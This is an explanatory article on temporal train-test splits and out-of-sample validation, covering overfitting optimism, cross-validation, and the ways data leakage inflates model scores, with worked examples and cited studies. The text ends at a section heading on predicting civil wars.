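# Temporal Train-Test Splits and Out-of-Sample Validation in Predictive Modelling

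## Fitting the data in hand and predicting new data

Predictive modelling uses past cases, each with some inputs and a known outcome, to build a rule that predicts the outcomes of new cases. Lenders build such rules from old loans, hospitals from old patients, and weather services from old observations. The usual measure of a rule is its error, some average of the gap between prediction and outcome. People want to know the error on cases they do not yet have, but they can only compute it on cases they do have. In out-of-sample validation, they therefore fit the rule on part of the data and score it on the rest. If the data are dated, they can use a temporal train-test split, fitting the model on data from before a chosen date and testing it on data from after.

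A regression on pure noise gives an idea of how much this matters. Take a table with 100 rows. The outcome column holds random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Forty input columns hold more random numbers, drawn from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and none of them has anything to do with the outcome. The best anyone can do is to predict 0 for every row, with an expected squared error of 1. Now fit an ordinary least-squares regression, which picks the 40 coefficients that make the average squared gap between prediction and outcome as small as possible over the 100 rows. (Leave out the intercept, to keep the arithmetic clean.)

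The expected squared error on those 100 rows is 0.6. The 100 outcomes form one point in a 100-dimensional space. Combinations of 40 columns can reach only a flat 40-dimensional slice of it, and least squares picks the point in the slice nearest to the outcomes. The noise has the same expected squared length in each of the 100 directions, so on average the fit absorbs the 40% that lies inside the slice. An analyst who looked only at these rows would report that the inputs explain about 40% of the variance.

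If we then apply the 40 coefficients to a new row from the same source, the expected squared error is 1 + 40/59, or about 1.68. The regression does much worse than always guessing 0.

The 0.6 is the in-sample error, or training error, which is the model's error on the data used to fit it. The 1.68 is an out-of-sample error, the error on data that played no part in fitting or choosing the model. This error is larger because the model overfitted, meaning its coefficients followed chance patterns in these 100 rows that do not recur in new data.

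### Optimism

Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, attributes the bias to using the data twice, once to fit the model and again to check it. This bias has an exact formula, which takes only a few lines to derive for squared error.

Write $y_i$ for the outcome in row $i$ and $\hat f_i$ for the fitted value there. Let $y_i^*$ be a second outcome that the same source might have produced at the same inputs, with the same mean and variance as $y_i$ but its own independent noise. Optimism is the expected amount by which the error on the old outcomes understates the error on the new ones. For one row it is

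$$E[(y_i^* - \hat f_i)^2] - E[(y_i - \hat f_i)^2].$$

Expand both squares. The terms in $y_i^2$ and $y_i^{*2}$ have the same expectation and cancel, and so do the terms in $\hat f_i^2$. What remains is $2E[y_i \hat f_i] - 2E[y_i^* \hat f_i]$. The new outcome had no part in the fit, so $E[y_i^* \hat f_i]$ is just the product of the two means, which leaves twice the covariance of $y_i$ and $\hat f_i$. Averaging over the $n$ rows gives

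$$\text{optimism} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Cov}(y_i, \hat f_i).$$

The covariance measures how strongly each fitted value moves with its own outcome. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that the identity needs no assumption about the fitting method.

In least squares, each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs. The covariance between a row's fitted value and its outcome is the weight on that outcome times the noise variance $\sigma^2$. If there are $d$ inputs and none is a linear combination of the others, these weights add up to $d$ over all the rows, so the optimism is $2d\sigma^2/n$.

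In the noise regression, that is 2 × 40/100 = 0.8, and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Calculating the error directly gives the same result. The fitted values should all be 0 but scatter around 0 with an average square of 0.4, and new outcomes have a variance of 1, which adds up to 1.4.

The optimism grows with the number of fitted parameters relative to the number of rows. Efron illustrated this with a two-parameter model that predicted the success of a professional football player's 100 field-goal attempts from distance. The model got 31 of the 100 kicks wrong, an error rate of 0.310, and Efron estimated the optimism at only 0.012. On a random 20 of the same kicks, the model got 8 wrong, and the estimated optimism rose to 0.066.

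The 1.4 is still short of 1.68, because it supposes that new cases arrive with exactly the old inputs. That can happen, say in an experiment that repeats the same doses, but a new loan applicant or a new patient brings new inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, prove that for least squares fresh inputs never cost less than the old ones. With Gaussian inputs and $d$ below $n - 1$, they put the extra cost at

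$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}\cdot\frac{d+1}{n-d-1},$$

which here is 0.4 × 41/59, or 0.28, and closes the gap.

The reason lies in how the rows pin down the coefficients. In some directions the 100 training rows happen to vary very little, so they leave the coefficients loose there. On the training rows themselves this does small harm, since those rows hardly extend in the loose directions. New rows do extend in them, and any error in the coefficients then shows in full. The effect is mild with few inputs and ruinous with many, as the same formulas show for other numbers of noise inputs:

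| Noise inputs, with 100 rows | Training error | New outcomes at the same inputs | Fresh rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.68 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 11.00 |

The model with the lowest training error is by far the worst predictor. But a very low training error does not prove overfitting. A regression with more inputs than rows can reproduce every training outcome exactly, and Patil and colleagues describe models of this kind that still predict new cases well because they behave smoothly between the training points. Others fluctuate wildly between those points but also have zero training error, so training error can't be used to tell the two kinds apart.

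The formula for new rows assumes Gaussian inputs, a linear relation and a known noise variance. When Rosset and Tibshirani simulated 50 heavier-tailed inputs on 100 rows, the extra error was well above the theoretical value. Analysts with real data seldom know whether the first two assumptions hold or what the noise variance is, which is the practical reason for the cruder method of setting some rows aside for testing.

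### Holding data out

The simplest version, the holdout method, splits the table in two. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) describes the usual procedure, which assigns about two thirds of the rows at random to a training set, fits the model to them, and counts its errors on the remaining rows, the test set. The test outcomes did not affect the fit, so the covariance that creates optimism is zero.

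In most projects, the analyst must also choose a kind of model and set its hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before fitting, such as how deep a decision tree may grow or how strongly to penalise large coefficients. These choices require another portion of data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a practical guide, separates three uses. The training set is for estimating the model's parameters, the validation set is for choosing between candidate models and settings, and the test set is for scoring the one procedure finally chosen, after the analyst has frozen it.

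It is easy to use test data for validation without noticing. Suppose someone trains a neural network and stops when its error on some held-out rows begins to rise. Those rows helped to shape the model, so the guide counts them as development data, whatever they are called. Raschka's rule is to use the test set once. The selected model's validation score is already slightly too good, because the analyst chose the model for that score.

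That bias may not matter much when choosing between models. As Raschka notes, if three models score 75%, 70% and 65%, and every score is ten percentage points too low, their order stays the same. The bias does matter when someone reports the score as the accuracy to expect. Refitting the chosen model on the training and validation rows together usually helps, but it leaves that exact model untested unless an untouched test set remains.

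The score from a single split also depends heavily on chance, since a different shuffle gives a different model and a different test set. k-fold cross-validation reduces this dependence by using several splits. In the common five-fold form, described in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), the analyst shuffles the rows, divides them into five equal folds, fits the model on four and scores it on the fifth. The analyst repeats the fitting and scoring until each fold has served once as the test set, then averages the five scores. Ten folds are just as common. At the extreme, each fold is a single row, and the analyst fits as many models as there are rows.

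*Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) traces the practice of testing predictions on data not used to fit them to Larson, who in 1931 split an educational data set at random to measure how far a regression's correlation shrank on new cases, and to Horst, who found a similar drop in 1941 when predicting success in marriage. In criminology, the two samples might be several years apart, which makes them early temporal splits. In 1968, Mosteller and Tukey gave the first clear general account of the version that leaves out one row at a time, and remarked that it "squeezes the data almost dry." Stone extended cross-validation to choosing a predictor as well as assessing it, adding a second level of left-out data so that the assessment also covered the choice. He preferred "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence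 about it."

Cross-validation still requires some caution because it assumes that the rows are independent draws from one unchanging source. If they are, it does not matter which rows go in which fold, and any row can represent a future one. Raschka names time series as the standard exception, because observations close in time tend to resemble each other.

Even where the assumption holds, cross-validation can be a poor guide to the error of a particular fitted model. In his survey *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), Efron simulated 100 data sets on 200 transplant patients and fitted a model to each, knowing the true error every time. The cross-validated error averaged 1.16, close to the true average of 1.07, but it tended to be lower for the data sets where the true error was higher. It was estimating the fitting procedure's average error over many data sets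 of that size, so it didn't show whether a particular model was better or worse than average.

Error is harder to estimate from a small sample. In the same survey, Efron fitted a fourth-degree polynomial to 20 simulated points. Its training error was 1.99 and its true error at those inputs was 2.40, but leave-one-out cross-validation gave 3.59, with 40% of the total coming from a single point. In *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, Efron (1983) had already tried to get steadier estimates with the bootstrap, which refits the model on many random resamples of the rows.

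### Four claims that one score can serve

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats a test score as a measurement from which people draw inferences, much as psychologists treat the result of an intelligence test. In predictive modelling, people tend to draw four different inferences from the same score: that the model fits these rows, that it predicts other rows from the same period, that it predicts later periods, and that it has found the process that generates the data. Each inference needs more support than the one before, but people can cite a single figure, such as "94% accurate", for any of them.

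Training error measures only how well a model fits the rows it was trained on. The noise regression fit its training rows but was useless on any others. A random split or k-fold cross-validation can measure how well a model predicts other rows from the same period, provided the rows are independent. That is enough for many purposes. For example, a museum that has dated half its collection by hand and wants a model to date the other half does not need predictions for a later period.

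Predicting later periods requires either assuming that the source of the data stays the same or testing on later data. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, gives an example from a study that measured 6,033 genes in each of 102 men, about half of whom had prostate cancer. He split the men at random into two groups of 51 and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on one group. It misdiagnosed one man in the other group, an error rate of 2%. When he instead trained it on the men with the lowest identification numbers and tested it on those with the highest, it misdiagnosed 12, or 24%. The error rate of boosting, another tree-based method, rose from 4% to 28%.

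Efron suspected that the study had enrolled the men in roughly that order and that laboratory methods had shifted slightly along the way, but he could not confirm it. Any random split would have hidden the problem, because it spreads such a shift evenly over both groups. The loss of accuracy on later data varies a good deal from case to case. In a study of newborns, Efron's simpler model had a cross-validated error of 20% on the first year's data and 22% on the second year's.

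The hardest claim to support with a test score is that a model has found the underlying process. Working with the prostate data, Efron deleted all 348 genes that the random forest had used and trained a new forest on the rest. It used 364 other genes and made no mistakes on the test group. He deleted those genes too, and a third forest made one mistake. At most one of these models could describe how the disease works, yet their test scores are practically the same.

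A poor estimate can predict new data almost as well as a better one. Efron gives the example of 25 draws from a bell curve with an unknown centre. The median of the draws has an expected squared error 57% larger than the mean's as an estimate of the centre, but only 2% larger as a prediction of the next draw. Most of the prediction error comes from the next draw's own randomness, which neither estimate can reduce.

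## How a random split lets a model fill in between neighbouring moments

Rows with dates are rarely independent. Today's temperature is close to yesterday's, and a ship that was burning 600 litres of fuel an hour one second ago is almost certainly still burning about 600. Statisticians call this resemblance between observations close in time serial dependence, and measure it with autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted by some number of steps.

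Drift is a separate problem, in which the data, or the relation between the inputs and the outcome, change over time. For example, engines wear, prices rise, and fraudsters drop a trick that banks have learned to spot. A series is stationary if its statistical properties stay the same throughout, but it can still have strong serial dependence. In a steady climate, departures from the seasonal average hover around zero for decades, yet a warm day tends to follow a warm day.

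Suppose an analyst has one row per day and holds out 20% of the rows at random. About 96% of the held-out days (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) will have a training day right next to them, and 64% will have one on each side. If the date, or any input that changes slowly, lets the model identify which training rows are close in time to a test row, the model can interpolate by predicting a value near their outcomes. In real use, later rows do not exist yet, so the model has to forecast from past rows alone, often over a long stretch.

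Long-lasting events cause the same problem. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for detecting attacks on industrial control systems, describes random splits as a recurring weakness in that field. Attacks fill continuous stretches of a recording, so shuffling puts some seconds of an attack into the training set and others into the test set. A detector can then score well on attacks that were partly in its training data.

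Drift inflates the score from a random split even when neighbouring rows are independent. Suppose the average outcome is 10 in the first year, then 12, 14, 16 and 18, with independent noise of variance 1 around each average. A simple model predicts each year's average from its training rows, or the latest average it has if the year has no training rows. With plenty of rows, its mean squared error on a random fifth of them is about 1, because the training set covers all five years. Trained on the first four years and tested on the fifth, it predicts 16 where the average is 18, so its error is about 1 + 2² = 5.

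### A random walk

A simulated random walk starts at zero and takes a thousand random steps of +1 or −1, and a dataset records the position after each step. A nearest-neighbour model whose only input is the date, here the step number, predicts a row by copying the value of the training row with the closest date.

The steps are independent and each has variance 1, so the expected squared difference between two positions equals the number of steps between them.

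The variance of a set of values is half the average squared difference between two values picked at random. Two random dates out of 1,000 are about 333 steps apart on average, so the variance of the whole series is about 167.

With 20% of the rows held out at random, the nearest training row is one step away for 96% of the test rows and two steps away for nearly all the rest. The average distance is 1/(1 − 0.04), or about 1.04, which is also the mean squared error. Dividing this error by the variance of the test outcomes and subtracting the result from 1 gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the test average, and negative for anything worse. Here R² is 1 − 1.04/167, or about 0.99.

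When the same model is trained on the first 800 steps and tested on the last 200, the closest training date is always step 800, so the model predicts the same value for all 200 rows. Its expected squared error is 1 at step 801 and 200 at step 1,000, and averages about 100 over the test period. The last 200 positions have a variance of about 33 around their own average, which puts R² near −2. R² can't be positive in any run, because no constant prediction has a lower squared error than the test average.

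Copying the last known value is the best possible forecast of a random walk, so a more sophisticated method would do no better. Under either split, the model contains no information about where the walk will go next. If the model instead draws a straight line between the training rows on either side of each gap, its error on the random split falls to about 0.58. Someone who knew the walk's entire past would still have an expected squared error of 1 when forecasting one step ahead, so the random split gives a score that no forecaster could expect to reach.

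The score also depends on how often the data are recorded. If the analyst keeps only every tenth row of the walk, the error on a random split rises to about 10.4 and R² falls to 0.94, even though the walk is the same and just as hard to forecast.

The problem also affects stationary series, which return to a fixed level, unlike a random walk. If each value in such a series is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise, the correlation between two rows shrinks by the same factor with every step between them. The table gives the expected result for the copying model on 1,000 rows, with the error measured against the long-run variance of the series.

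| Correlation between neighbouring rows | R² on a random 20% | R² on the last 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | −0.91 |
| 0.5 | −0.02 | −0.99 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

If the rows are independent, the copied value is noise and both tests give the same bad score. The gap between the scores grows as the correlation rises, but it is a little smaller at 0.99 than at 0.9, because rows then resemble each other for long enough that copying also improves some of the real forecasts.

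### A ship's fuel, second by second

Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, compared the two kinds of split on records from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker, the Sir Wilfrid Laurier, logged once a second from August 2024 to June 2025. After removing manoeuvres, slow sailing and faulty readings, the researchers had about 3.9 million records of steady cruising. They used six models to predict the main engines' fuel flow from the ship's speed, its draft (how deep the hull sits in the water), and the wind and waves.

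The inputs did not include the date or any past fuel reading. The models could still fill in between neighbouring seconds, because those seconds have almost the same speed, draft and weather, and almost the same fuel flow.

In the first test, the researchers trained the models on a random 80% of the records and scored them on the rest. They then repeated this with ten new random seeds. The typical test error varied little, with a standard deviation below 0.08 litres per hour for every model. This rules out a lucky split but not a leak, since every split scatters neighbouring seconds across the training and test sets.

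For the second test, they trained on the earliest 80% of the same records and tested on the latest 20%. The table shows the results for random forest, XGBoost (a widely used form of boosting) and ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients).

| Model | R², random split | R², chronological split | Predictions within 15% of the truth, random | Same, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
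| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.36 | over 99% | 58% |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | −0.10 | over 99% | 59% |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 74% | 82% |

The two tree-based models had an R² above 0.98 on their own training data under both splits. Under the random split, their test scores were close to their training scores, so the usual check for overfitting, which compares the two, would not have shown a problem. The order of the models also reversed between the splits, as the other linear models improved along with ridge regression. Anyone who had chosen a model by the random split would have picked random forest, which was the worst of the six on later data.

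Trees gain more from the leak than linear models do because they can split the data into very small regions, each holding a few minutes of one voyage. A linear model has only one coefficient per input for all eleven months, so it can't memorize individual stretches.

The negative scores also have causes other than the removal of the leak. Trees cannot predict a value outside the range of their training outcomes. The draft also stayed at 5.995 metres throughout the study's final hold-out period, although it had taken several values in training and both tree-based models relied on it heavily. In that period, a three-coefficient formula in which fuel use grows with the cube of speed beat every tuned tree-based model that used the same speed reading. Chittamuru and colleagues suspect that data from more ships, seasons and loads might narrow the gap or even reverse it. One ship over eleven months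 is too little to conclude that linear models generally forecast fuel use better, but it is enough to show that a model can score 0.99 on a random split and still be unable to predict the following weeks.

The sampling rate matters here, as it did in the random walk. Older studies of ship fuel often used noon reports, which crews write once a day, and Chittamuru and colleagues consider random splits comparatively harmless for such data. Researchers kept using random splits when sensors began to record every minute or second. Xie and colleagues, whose study is in the Chittamuru review, reached an R² of 0.9977 for an oil tanker with random splits of one-second data from less than four and a half days.

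### How large the leak is

A one-second log is an extreme case, and in many other datasets the leak is small. Comparing its size across datasets requires a common score. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as fraud or no fraud, researchers often use the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

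In *RainCheck*, Alve, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) tested a real counterpart of the date-only model, using rainfall records from 35 weather stations in Bangladesh to predict whether it would rain the next day. A random forest given only the station and the date had an AUC of 0.889 on a random split. When they trained it on the years up to 1999 and tested it on 2005 to 2014, its AUC was 0.835, lower than the 0.859 of a simple table of how often it rains at each station at that time of year. The leak in the random split probably comes mostly from other stations on the same day and less from neighbouring days. When the inputs were recent rainfall and the season instead, the random forest scored 0.883 on the random split and 0.879 on the later years. The leak almost disappears because those inputs describe the weather before the forecast and give the model no easy way to look up the day in question.

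Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured leakage across 2,047 public datasets, all with yes-or-no outcomes and half with fewer than about 1,900 rows. For each kind of mistake, Roth generally ran two versions of five-fold cross-validation on the same dataset, one correct and one with a single deliberate error. Both versions used the same folds and random seed, and the difference in AUC measures the effect of that error.

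This design cannot detect the effect of time because the "correct" version also uses random folds, so if rows depend on their neighbours, the leak is already in the baseline. Roth therefore ran a separate experiment on datasets with a time column. A search of column names found 129 candidates, of which 92 recorded currency prices and 14 others had genuine timestamps. The remaining 23 matched on columns that were not timestamps, such as weekly working hours.

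For each dataset, Roth compared random folds with walk-forward evaluation, in which the model trains on the earliest rows, predicts the next block, adds that block to its training data and repeats. The early walk-forward models train on few rows, so they would do worse even if time made no difference. Roth therefore added a control with training sets of the same growing sizes, filled from shuffled rows. The control's AUC minus the walk-forward AUC is the part of the gap between random folds and walk-forward evaluation that only time can explain.

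It averaged +0.023 on the 14 datasets with real timestamps and was positive on eight of them (57%). It was +0.002 on the 23 datasets with false time columns and −0.006 on the currency series.

Currency prices wander much like a random walk, but the currency result differs because what matters is the dependence in the outcome the model has to predict. In a random walk, each position depends on its neighbours but the steps are independent, so a model that has to predict whether the next step goes up or down gains nothing from knowing the steps around it. Roth chose the currency data as a control for this kind of reason, since past prices in an efficient market don't help predict the next move.

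The average of +0.023 comes largely from a few datasets. The largest contribution was from credit card fraud, at +0.12 on a subsample of 20,000 rows. On the full data of about 284,000 rows, after the size control, the effect was only +0.013. Both the amount of data and the control changed, so we can't tell how much of the drop each caused. If the average includes the +0.12, that figure supplied more than a third of the total, and replacing it with +0.013 would lower the average to about 0.015. Electricity prices and a drug directory each showed about +0.03. Roth also warns that 14 benchmark datasets set no upper limit on the effect, since working systems can contain leaks that this experiment could not detect, such as inputs that include future information.

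Even within one dataset, the leak can appear for some test days and not others. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) trained three models to predict clicks on 40 million online ads shown over ten days in October 2014. It compared a random split with temporal splits at two forecast origins, the dates when a model stops seeing data and starts predicting. At the first origin, the random split overstated the AUC for the next day by about 0.014 for all three models. With the origin one day later, the difference was between −0.0009 and +0.0008. Part of the first gap may come from training size, because the random split had 20% more training rows than the first temporal split and only 1% more than the second. But training size cannot explain the whole effect, because from the second origin the random split again overstated the AUC, by 0.009 to 0.019, for test days two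 and three days further on.

The answer also depended on the score used. Liu measured how far the predicted click probabilities were from the actual click rates. For logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, the error on the random split was only about half the true next-day error at both origins, including the one where the AUC was fair.

Subtracting a standard amount therefore cannot correct a random-split score. The leak is large when neighbouring outcomes are very similar, when the inputs help a flexible model find those neighbours, or when conditions change between the training period and the time of use. Without dependence over time or drift, the leak can be close to zero.

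### Which model wins

The ship data show that a random split can rank the wrong model first. By 2024 researchers had begun to ask how much such splits distorted the benchmarks they use to compare methods for tabular data (data in rows and columns).

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 datasets from existing benchmarks. They judged that 53 might drift because the data were collected over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a temporal split. Most of the others could only be split randomly. The researchers then built their own benchmark from eight industrial datasets, covering subjects such as loan defaults, house prices and grocery delivery times, all with time-based splits.

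To isolate the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues made three temporal and three random splits of each dataset, with the same numbers of training, validation and test rows in both kinds, and averaged the results over 15 random seeds. They ran four models: XGBoost, two plain neural networks that differed in how they encode numbers, and a network that looks up similar training rows when it makes a prediction. Scores were generally worse on the temporal splits, and the order of the models changed. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks shrank on six of the datasets. They suggest that boosted trees may be better at exploiting leakage through time, or less robust to drift. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but either would make XGBoost look better on a random split than it would be in use.

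Replacing a random split with one that respects time order does not always change which model performs best. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) compares models that predict how widely a post or an article will spread. On a set of physics citations, CasFlow was best under the random split and CasTemp was best under the time-ordered one. On three other datasets, including posts from Twitter and Weibo, the same model was best under both splits, although the second and third places changed.

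*Beyond IID* (June 2026) introduces BeyondArena, a larger benchmark of 142 datasets, each split randomly, by time, or by group (for example, keeping all records from one hospital together) to suit its use. The right split depends on the question as well as the data. A bank analyst looking for fraud among past transactions that nobody has checked yet needs only a random split, and a temporal one would make the model look worse than it is. A colleague who wants to stop fraudulent payments as they come in needs a temporal split of the same table.

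BeyondArena also shows how an effect of dataset size can be mistaken for an effect of time. Tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables so that they can predict on a new one without further fitting, came out ahead on the random-split tasks and behind on the temporal ones. But 57% of the temporal datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest, and these models do poorly on large tables. Once the analysis accounted for size, temporal structure no longer had a significant effect on their rank. BeyondArena tests the effect of using the wrong split on only two datasets, both grouped, so the direct comparison for temporal data is still the one by Rubachev and colleagues, which keeps the same rows and sizes and changes only the order.

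## Other ways later information gets into training

Splitting by date stops a model from interpolating between neighbouring moments, but information from the test period can still reach the training data. Training and test rows can share an event, such as a commit that added several lines of code. The outcome in a training row can cover a period that extends past the split date. An input may be calculated from later data, or may use figures that a statistical office revised long after publishing them.

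### Rows that share an event or an origin

Software developers keep code in repositories, which store each batch of edits as a commit. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) used these records to trace 32.5 million lines of code in 120 repositories and to predict how long each line would last. A line counted as removed if a developer deleted its whole file, or deleted the line in a commit that cut more than 20 lines from that file. Smaller edits counted as local revision.

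The models had up to 196 inputs describing the line, the commit that added it, and its file, directory, author and repository. All of them date from the moment the developer added the line, which seemed to rule out later information. An early model that predicted whether a line would disappear within 90 days reached an AUC of 0.92, but Gurov did not believe it because nothing in the study's other models could explain so strong a result.

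To find the cause, Gurov kept the model and the lines the same and changed only how the lines were divided between training and test. Gurov scored the model by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that a model puts in the right order by how long they last. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. All the test lines came from the same half-year.

| How Gurov separated training from test lines | Concordance for removal |
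|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| Lines from one deletion event all on the same side | 0.77 |
| By the commit that added the line | about 0.75 |
| By directory | about 0.75 |
| Forward in time (training on earlier lines) | 0.72 |

An early draft of the study attributed the file split's higher concordance to lines being deleted together. Of the lines added in one half-year and deleted within a year, 44% were removed in the 100 largest deletion events, and a file split puts some lines from a large deletion in the training set and others in the test set. But when Gurov kept each deletion event entirely in one set, concordance fell only to 0.77. The commit split lowered it to 0.75, close to the forward result, even though it divides deletion events between the two sets.

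Lines added in the same commit therefore explain more of the leak. A commit often adds lines to several files, and those lines have the same author, the same commit size and much the same surroundings. Of the lines from one commit that are later removed, two thirds are removed in a single later commit. Splitting by file puts some of these lines into the training set along with their outcomes, so a flexible model can recognise the rest by the commit's characteristics and predict the same outcome.

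The two causes overlap, because a rule that keeps a deletion event on one side of the split also keeps many commits whole. The difference between 0.77 and 0.75 is also small, so these figures can't show exactly how much each cause contributes.

Forward test results also vary with the forecast origin. Gurov repeated the test at five origins from July 2022 to July 2024, and concordance for removal ranged from 0.55 to 0.72, depending on which projects were clearing out code at the time. The 0.72 in the table is the top of that range. Concordance for local revision varied less, from 0.70 to 0.76. The file split inflated the score by about 0.06 for local revision, compared with 0.11 for removal.

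Ranking lines only against others in the same project did not expose the leak either. With that ranking, predictions of removal scored 0.71 on the file split and 0.61 forward in time. The useful warning sign was that the score kept falling as the data was split into coarser groups, from file to commit to date. Few researchers in this field would have noticed it. Gurov found three predictive models among 22 published studies of how long code lasts, and nobody had tested any of them forward in time.

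Wet weather in the Bangladesh rainfall data also tends to cover many stations at once, and the median correlation between two stations for whether it rained on a given day is 0.51. A random split puts about 80% of the other stations' records for any test day into the training set, so a model given only the station and the date can learn which dates were wet. This is how the calendar-only random forest did better on the random split than any model that Alve and colleagues tested forward in time, even those given the previous week's rainfall.

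Alve and colleagues tested this explanation by deliberately giving a boosted model the average rain at all other stations on the day to be forecast, which raised its AUC on later years from 0.849 to 0.921. The leak also appeared in monthly totals. The calendar-only forest had a smaller average error than the seasonal average on a random split (77.3 against 83.9 millimetres) but a larger one on later years (87.1 against 80.3).

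Rain at other stations is a legitimate input if it fell before the forecast. Adding those stations' figures for the day the forecaster issues the prediction raised a boosted model's Brier skill score from 0.091 to 0.131. This score is the share of the seasonal average's squared error that a model removes. Using the figures from one day later would be a leak.

Splitting by date keeps related rows on the same side of the split if they share a date, such as the lines of one commit or the readings from different stations on one day. It can separate rows that are related over a longer period, such as one patient's records from before and after the split date.

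### Outcomes that run past the split

Each row has an input date and a date on which its outcome became known. Analysts usually split by input date. Suppose a model predicts whether lines of code will be deleted. Two lines written years apart, one in the training set and one in the test set, can be deleted in the same cleanup. If the training labels include that cleanup, they contain information from the test period, even though the rows are split in chronological order.

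Suppose an economist has one row per month and wants to predict growth over the following six months. She trains on the rows up to December and tests on the rows from January onward. The December outcome covers January to June, and the January outcome covers February to July, so the two outcomes share five of their six months.

Suppose that growth in each month is random and independent of every other month. No real forecast can then beat the long-run average. But two outcomes that share $s$ of their six months have a correlation of $s/6$, so the December outcome alone can explain $(5/6)^2$, or 69%, of the variance of the January outcome. The figure is 44% for February, 25% for March, 11% for April and 3% for May. To use this overlap, a model needs only an input that marks January as close to December, such as the date or a slowly changing price index.

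With a single temporal split, the overlap affects only the first five test rows. It adds about 13 percentage points to the variance explained over a one-year test period, but only about one point over ten years. With a random split, nearly every test row has overlapping neighbours in the training set.

The economist can find the problem by recording the date on which each training row's outcome was complete. At the end of December, nobody could yet have known the outcomes for the July to December rows. Dropping those six rows removes the overlap and leaves a gap between the training and test sets.

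Inputs can also include data from the period a model is supposed to predict. The Conference Board, an American business research organisation, publishes a composite leading index that is meant to signal where the economy is heading. It combines ten series, such as building permits, new orders and share prices. The Conference Board also publishes a coincident index of current activity. In 2007, McGuckin, Ozyildirim and Zarnowitz reported that the leading index improved real-time forecasts of the coincident index.

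Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, noticed that most of the equations in the earlier study used inputs from inside the forecast period. An equation for growth over six months could, for example, include data up to the fifth month. When they used only inputs from before the period, the leading index predicted the coincident index no better than an autoregressive model, which forecasts a series from its own past values. They thought the overlap and the use of revised data were possible reasons for that study's result.

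### Inputs built with later data

Analysts often smooth a noisy series with a centred average, which replaces each value with the mean of that value and its neighbours on both sides. Suppose the daily values are independent random numbers, and a model predicts tomorrow's value using the average of yesterday's, today's and tomorrow's values. That input alone explains a third of the variance of tomorrow's value. If the inputs also include yesterday's and today's values, a linear regression can multiply the average by three, subtract the other two, and get tomorrow's value exactly, giving an R² of 1 even though the series is unpredictable.

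A temporal split doesn't fix an input calculated from the next day's value, because the input is calculated the same way in the test rows. The model fails only in real use, when that value does not exist yet.

An analyst can check for this by cutting the raw data at a forecast origin, recalculating the inputs and comparing them with the stored ones. If a value from before the cut changes, it depended on later data. The check detects centred averages and imputation (filling in missing values) that used the whole sample. It can't detect a column that someone filled in after the event, unless the records show when each entry was made.

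*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leaks into eight types. The right-hand column shows how splitting by date would affect each type.

| Type of leak | Example | Effect of a temporal split |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Scoring the model on its training rows | Closes it |
| Preparing both sets together | Filling in missing values using all rows | Leaves it open |
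| Choosing inputs on both sets | Keeping the inputs that match the outcome best across the whole table | Leaves it open |
| Duplicates | The same record in both sets | Closes it only if the copies have the same date |
| Illegitimate inputs | Using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure | Leaves it open |
| Temporal leakage | Test rows that are older than some training rows | Closes it |
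| Dependent rows | Samples from one patient in both sets | Closes it only if the related rows fall on one side of the date |
| Sampling bias | Leaving borderline cases out of the test set | Leaves it open |

A temporal split fully prevents only two of the eight types of leakage. Illegitimate inputs are especially hard to deal with because no split can remove them. In a paper describing *bioLeak*, a software package for finding leaks, Korkmaz (2026) simulated 40 people with three measurements each and kept each person's measurements in one fold. With inputs that were mostly noise, a logistic regression had an AUC of 0.54. When Korkmaz added a column giving the share of each person's measurements labelled "case", the AUC rose to 0.92 with the same folds.

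*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list kept by Kapoor and Narayanan at Princeton University, included 41 reviews that found leakage across 30 fields as of its latest update in May 2024. These reviews identified 648 affected papers, up from 294 papers in 17 fields in Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 article. Only four of the reviews mention temporal leakage. The largest of the four found problems in 156 of 171 papers on predicting legal decisions, but that count also includes illegitimate inputs and dependent rows.

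The total is a poor measure of how common leakage is, because the list includes only fields in which someone looked for it. Most reviewers also read the papers without checking the code. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in their AI Snake Oil post *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that the real number is far higher.

### Predicting civil wars

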